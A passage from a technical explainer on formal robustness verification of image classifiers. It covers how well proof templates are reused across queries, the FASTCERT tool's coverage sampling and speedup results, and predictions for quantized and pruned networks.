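To see how much coverage varies, Das and colleagues tested six MNIST and six CIFAR-10 networks. All had seven layers of 200 neurons, but the six networks for each dataset were trained differently. One had standard training. Another had PGD training, which searches for altered images that fool the network and trains on those, without proving anything. The other four were trained with CPD, SABR, TAPS and CURE, which aim to produce networks that a verifier can certify. CPD is designed to defend against patch attacks.

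The study used 100 images per network. The queries were 1,000 random sets of 1 to 30 pixels per image, all 2×2 patches and, for MNIST, the combined changes in rotation, contrast and brightness. DeepZ computed every neuron's interval, and the researchers counted the queries that a single L∞ template covered at each layer.

Layer depth had the clearest effect. At the first layer, joint stability usually fell steeply as p rose, and the template covered very few queries. At later layers, joint stability fell much less and the template covered more queries. Patches and geometric changes showed patterns similar to those for random pixels.

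Coverage also depended on the training method. It was generally lower for standard and PGD training than for certified training, mainly in the early layers on MNIST but in every layer on CIFAR-10. Coverage also varied among the certified methods. At layer 2 on MNIST, the template covered roughly 80% of the queries for TAPS but less than 60% for CPD. The TAPS and SABR networks even had some coverage at the first layer on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10.

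The CURE network for MNIST shows why the level p matters. Few of its neurons were stable in nearly all queries, but many were stable in 60% to 80% of them, which is enough for a template that covers only that share of queries. So coverage was still 60% to 80% from layer 2 on.

The exceptions are the CIFAR-10 networks with standard and PGD training. Their early layers had high joint stability, but templates there still covered few queries. Stability depends only on whether an interval crosses zero. If a neuron lies between 1 and 2 in one query and between 5 and 6 in another, it is active in both, but a template covering both must stretch from 1 to 6. Das and colleagues suggest that the intervals in these layers don't align well enough, and that the more complex CIFAR-10 images take more layers to become similar. Another likely reason is that the template comes from the largest L∞ attack against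 which the verifier can prove the network robust, and this attack tends to be very small without certified training.

Low joint stability is therefore a good reason to avoid templates, but high joint stability doesn't guarantee that they will work.

### FASTCERT: measuring before deciding

Since coverage is so hard to predict, Das and colleagues built a tool, FASTCERT, that measures it for each image before deciding whether to use templates:

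1. At each candidate layer, FASTCERT makes sets of one, two and four templates.
2. It pushes 200 sample queries to that layer and counts how many of them each set covers.
3. It discards every set with coverage below ρ_min, and at each layer keeps the remaining set with the highest coverage.
4. It verifies all the queries with the sets it kept. If it kept none, it uses ordinary verification.

For one image, FASTCERT placed two templates at each of layers 2 and 3 and one at each of layers 4 and 5. The older policy always places one template at layer 2 and one at layer 3.

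The researchers chose 200 samples because the estimates varied considerably up to about 150 samples and then settled. If the true coverage is 50%, the estimate from 200 samples has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, which rarely matters because most layers have coverage well above or below the threshold.

Sampling is practical here because each image had up to 75,000 queries. The queries came from two tools that verify robustness to few-pixel attacks, Calzone and its successor CoVerD, which *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced. These tools cover every triple of pixels by verifying larger sets that contain the triples. In the same way, the sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4} together contain all six pairs of four pixels. If verification fails for a large set, the tool divides it into smaller ones. The queries therefore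 differ greatly in size, and some allow more than 100 pixels to change, which makes this a demanding test for templates.

For a patch attack with 729 queries, 200 samples would be more than a quarter of the workload, so FASTCERT would need to draw them from the actual queries and keep the results.

### Results over 48 configurations

The evaluation used six networks per dataset, both query generators, and both zonotopes and boxes, which makes 48 configurations. Each network had 750,000 queries from ten images. These rows show the range of results with Calzone on MNIST:

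| Training | Shape | Coverage, older policy | Coverage, FASTCERT | Speedup, older policy | Speedup, FASTCERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPD, network "CPDBig" | zonotope | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| PGD | zonotope | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| Standard | zonotope | 56.0% | 90.2% | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| Standard | box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.87 | 0.98 |

The speedups are relative to verification without templates. The coverage rates appear to count only provable queries, because in several rows of the full results they exceed the share of queries that the verifier could prove. The coverage rate therefore has to be multiplied by that share to get ρ for the cost model. On the CURE network for MNIST, for example, FASTCERT's templates covered 85.3%, but only 44.5% of the queries were provable, so ρ was about 0.38 and the speedup was only 1.24.

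On the PGD network, FASTCERT raised coverage from almost nothing to 88.7% by using other layers. The small speedup suggests that most matches came late and skipped less than a third of the layers. The two rows for standard training are for the same network, where templates clearly saved time with zonotopes but matched nothing with boxes, even though the verifier could still prove 89.7% of the queries with boxes.

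FASTCERT was faster than the older policy in 46 configurations, equally fast in one and slightly slower in one. On average it was 1.13 times faster. (The abstract on Das and colleagues' group website gives 1.3, but the results in the paper average to 1.13.) The slower configuration was a convolutional network, where the speedup over using no templates was 1.06, compared with 1.08 under the older policy. FASTCERT sets its threshold as if all layers took equally long, which is probably a poor approximation for networks that mix convolutional and fully connected layers.

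The older policy made verification slower in 19 of the 48 configurations, by 10.1% on average. With 75,000 queries per image, making a template adds almost no time, so nearly all of the slowdown must come from matching. FASTCERT was slower than ordinary verification in only seven configurations, by 1.6% on average. In those seven, the older policy slowed verification by almost 12%.

Much of FASTCERT's advantage comes from avoiding slowdowns. In half of the configurations, it was at most 8% faster than using no templates. Every speedup above 1.53 came from the two CPDBig networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. This explains much of the difference between the study and the earlier results, because FANC was tested only on networks with CPD training, the kind on which templates also worked best here.

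### Limits of the study

FASTCERT handles one network and one image at a time, and the largest network had 8,448 neurons. Ten images per network is a small sample, despite the large number of queries. Das and colleagues left SABR and TAPS out of this evaluation because the verifier could prove far fewer of their queries, so they did not measure whether the high coverage for TAPS in the limit study leads to a speedup.

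The experiments also used only incomplete verification. Calzone and CoVerD normally pass the smallest unproved pixel sets to a complete solver, and templates don't speed up that step. If the solver takes half of the total time, speeding up the other half by a factor of 1.4 makes the whole process only 1.17 times faster.

A better verifier can save far more time than templates. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents one that computes a linear lower bound on the margin, works out how far each pixel could reduce that bound, and subtracts the three largest reductions. This covers every set of three pixels at once, so the verifier doesn't have to start from a long list of pixel sets. It splits the problem into smaller cases only if the bound is too weak.

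On one fully connected MNIST network, FocusBranch took 4.7 seconds per image for three-pixel attacks, compared with 232.2 seconds for an improved version of CoVerD. Both proved all 91 candidate images. Part of the speedup comes from processing many cases together on graphics cards, which the improved CoVerD can't do. For five-pixel attacks on eleven networks, FocusBranch proved 641 of 740 cases, compared with 375 for the improved CoVerD and 100 for the original.

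Such a verifier also reduces the time that templates can save. Templates are worthwhile when there are thousands of similar queries, and FocusBranch often replaces those with a few broad ones.

### What the stability argument predicts for compressed networks

Das and colleagues didn't test compressed networks, but their stability argument holds for any network.

After fine quantization, such as to float16 or int16, templates should cover about as many queries as on the original network. If rounding moves a neuron's input by at most Δ, a stable neuron can become unstable only if its interval lies within Δ of zero, which should be true of very few neurons. FANC's results are broadly consistent with this, since coverage with float16 and int16 was similar in most cases.

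With int8, coverage fell markedly on both CIFAR-10 networks. On the convolutional one, it fell from 69% to 49% for random three-pixel queries, even though int8 changed that network less than the other three, as measured by FANC's distance c. So the size of the change alone doesn't predict how much coverage is lost.

The argument also implies a risk in widening templates. Suppose a template allows a neuron's input to be between 0.02 and 0.3, and the compressed network computes 0.05 for the unaltered image. Widening by 0.1 around that value moves the lower limit to −0.05, so the neuron becomes unstable in the template even if it is stable in every query. This may be one reason many of FANC's templates failed the recheck on networks that had hardly changed. Stopping the widening at zero whenever the neuron's input stays on one side of zero in the sampled queries would avoid the problem.

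Pruning can make a network easier to verify but less accurate. With fewer incoming weights, a neuron's interval tends to be narrower and less likely to cross zero. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* that the share of unstable neurons, whose intervals cross zero, generally fell as they pruned more. When they removed 97% of the convolutional weights from a CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks, the share of images that a complete verifier could verify rose from 1.5% to 23.5%, and the time per image fell from 279 to 135 seconds. Accuracy dropped from 82.4% to 62.2%.

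Templates made on such a pruned network might therefore cover more queries than templates made on the original. But templates transferred from the original probably wouldn't fit, because the researchers reset the remaining weights to their initial values and retrained after every round of pruning. Templates can also save less time when ordinary verification is faster.

A developer who already has templates doesn't need to rely on these predictions. The cost of making the templates is already spent, so for the next compressed network they save time if

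$$\rho>\frac{m}{r}+\frac{\eta m}{(L-k)\,\nu}.$$

With 16 templates, 729 queries and a matching overhead of 0.03 at layer 2 of seven, the threshold is only about 6%. The verifier can recheck the templates, start on the queries in random order, and stop using the templates if coverage over the first hundred or so queries is below the threshold. It has to settle those queries anyway, so the trial adds little work beyond the recheck and the comparisons.
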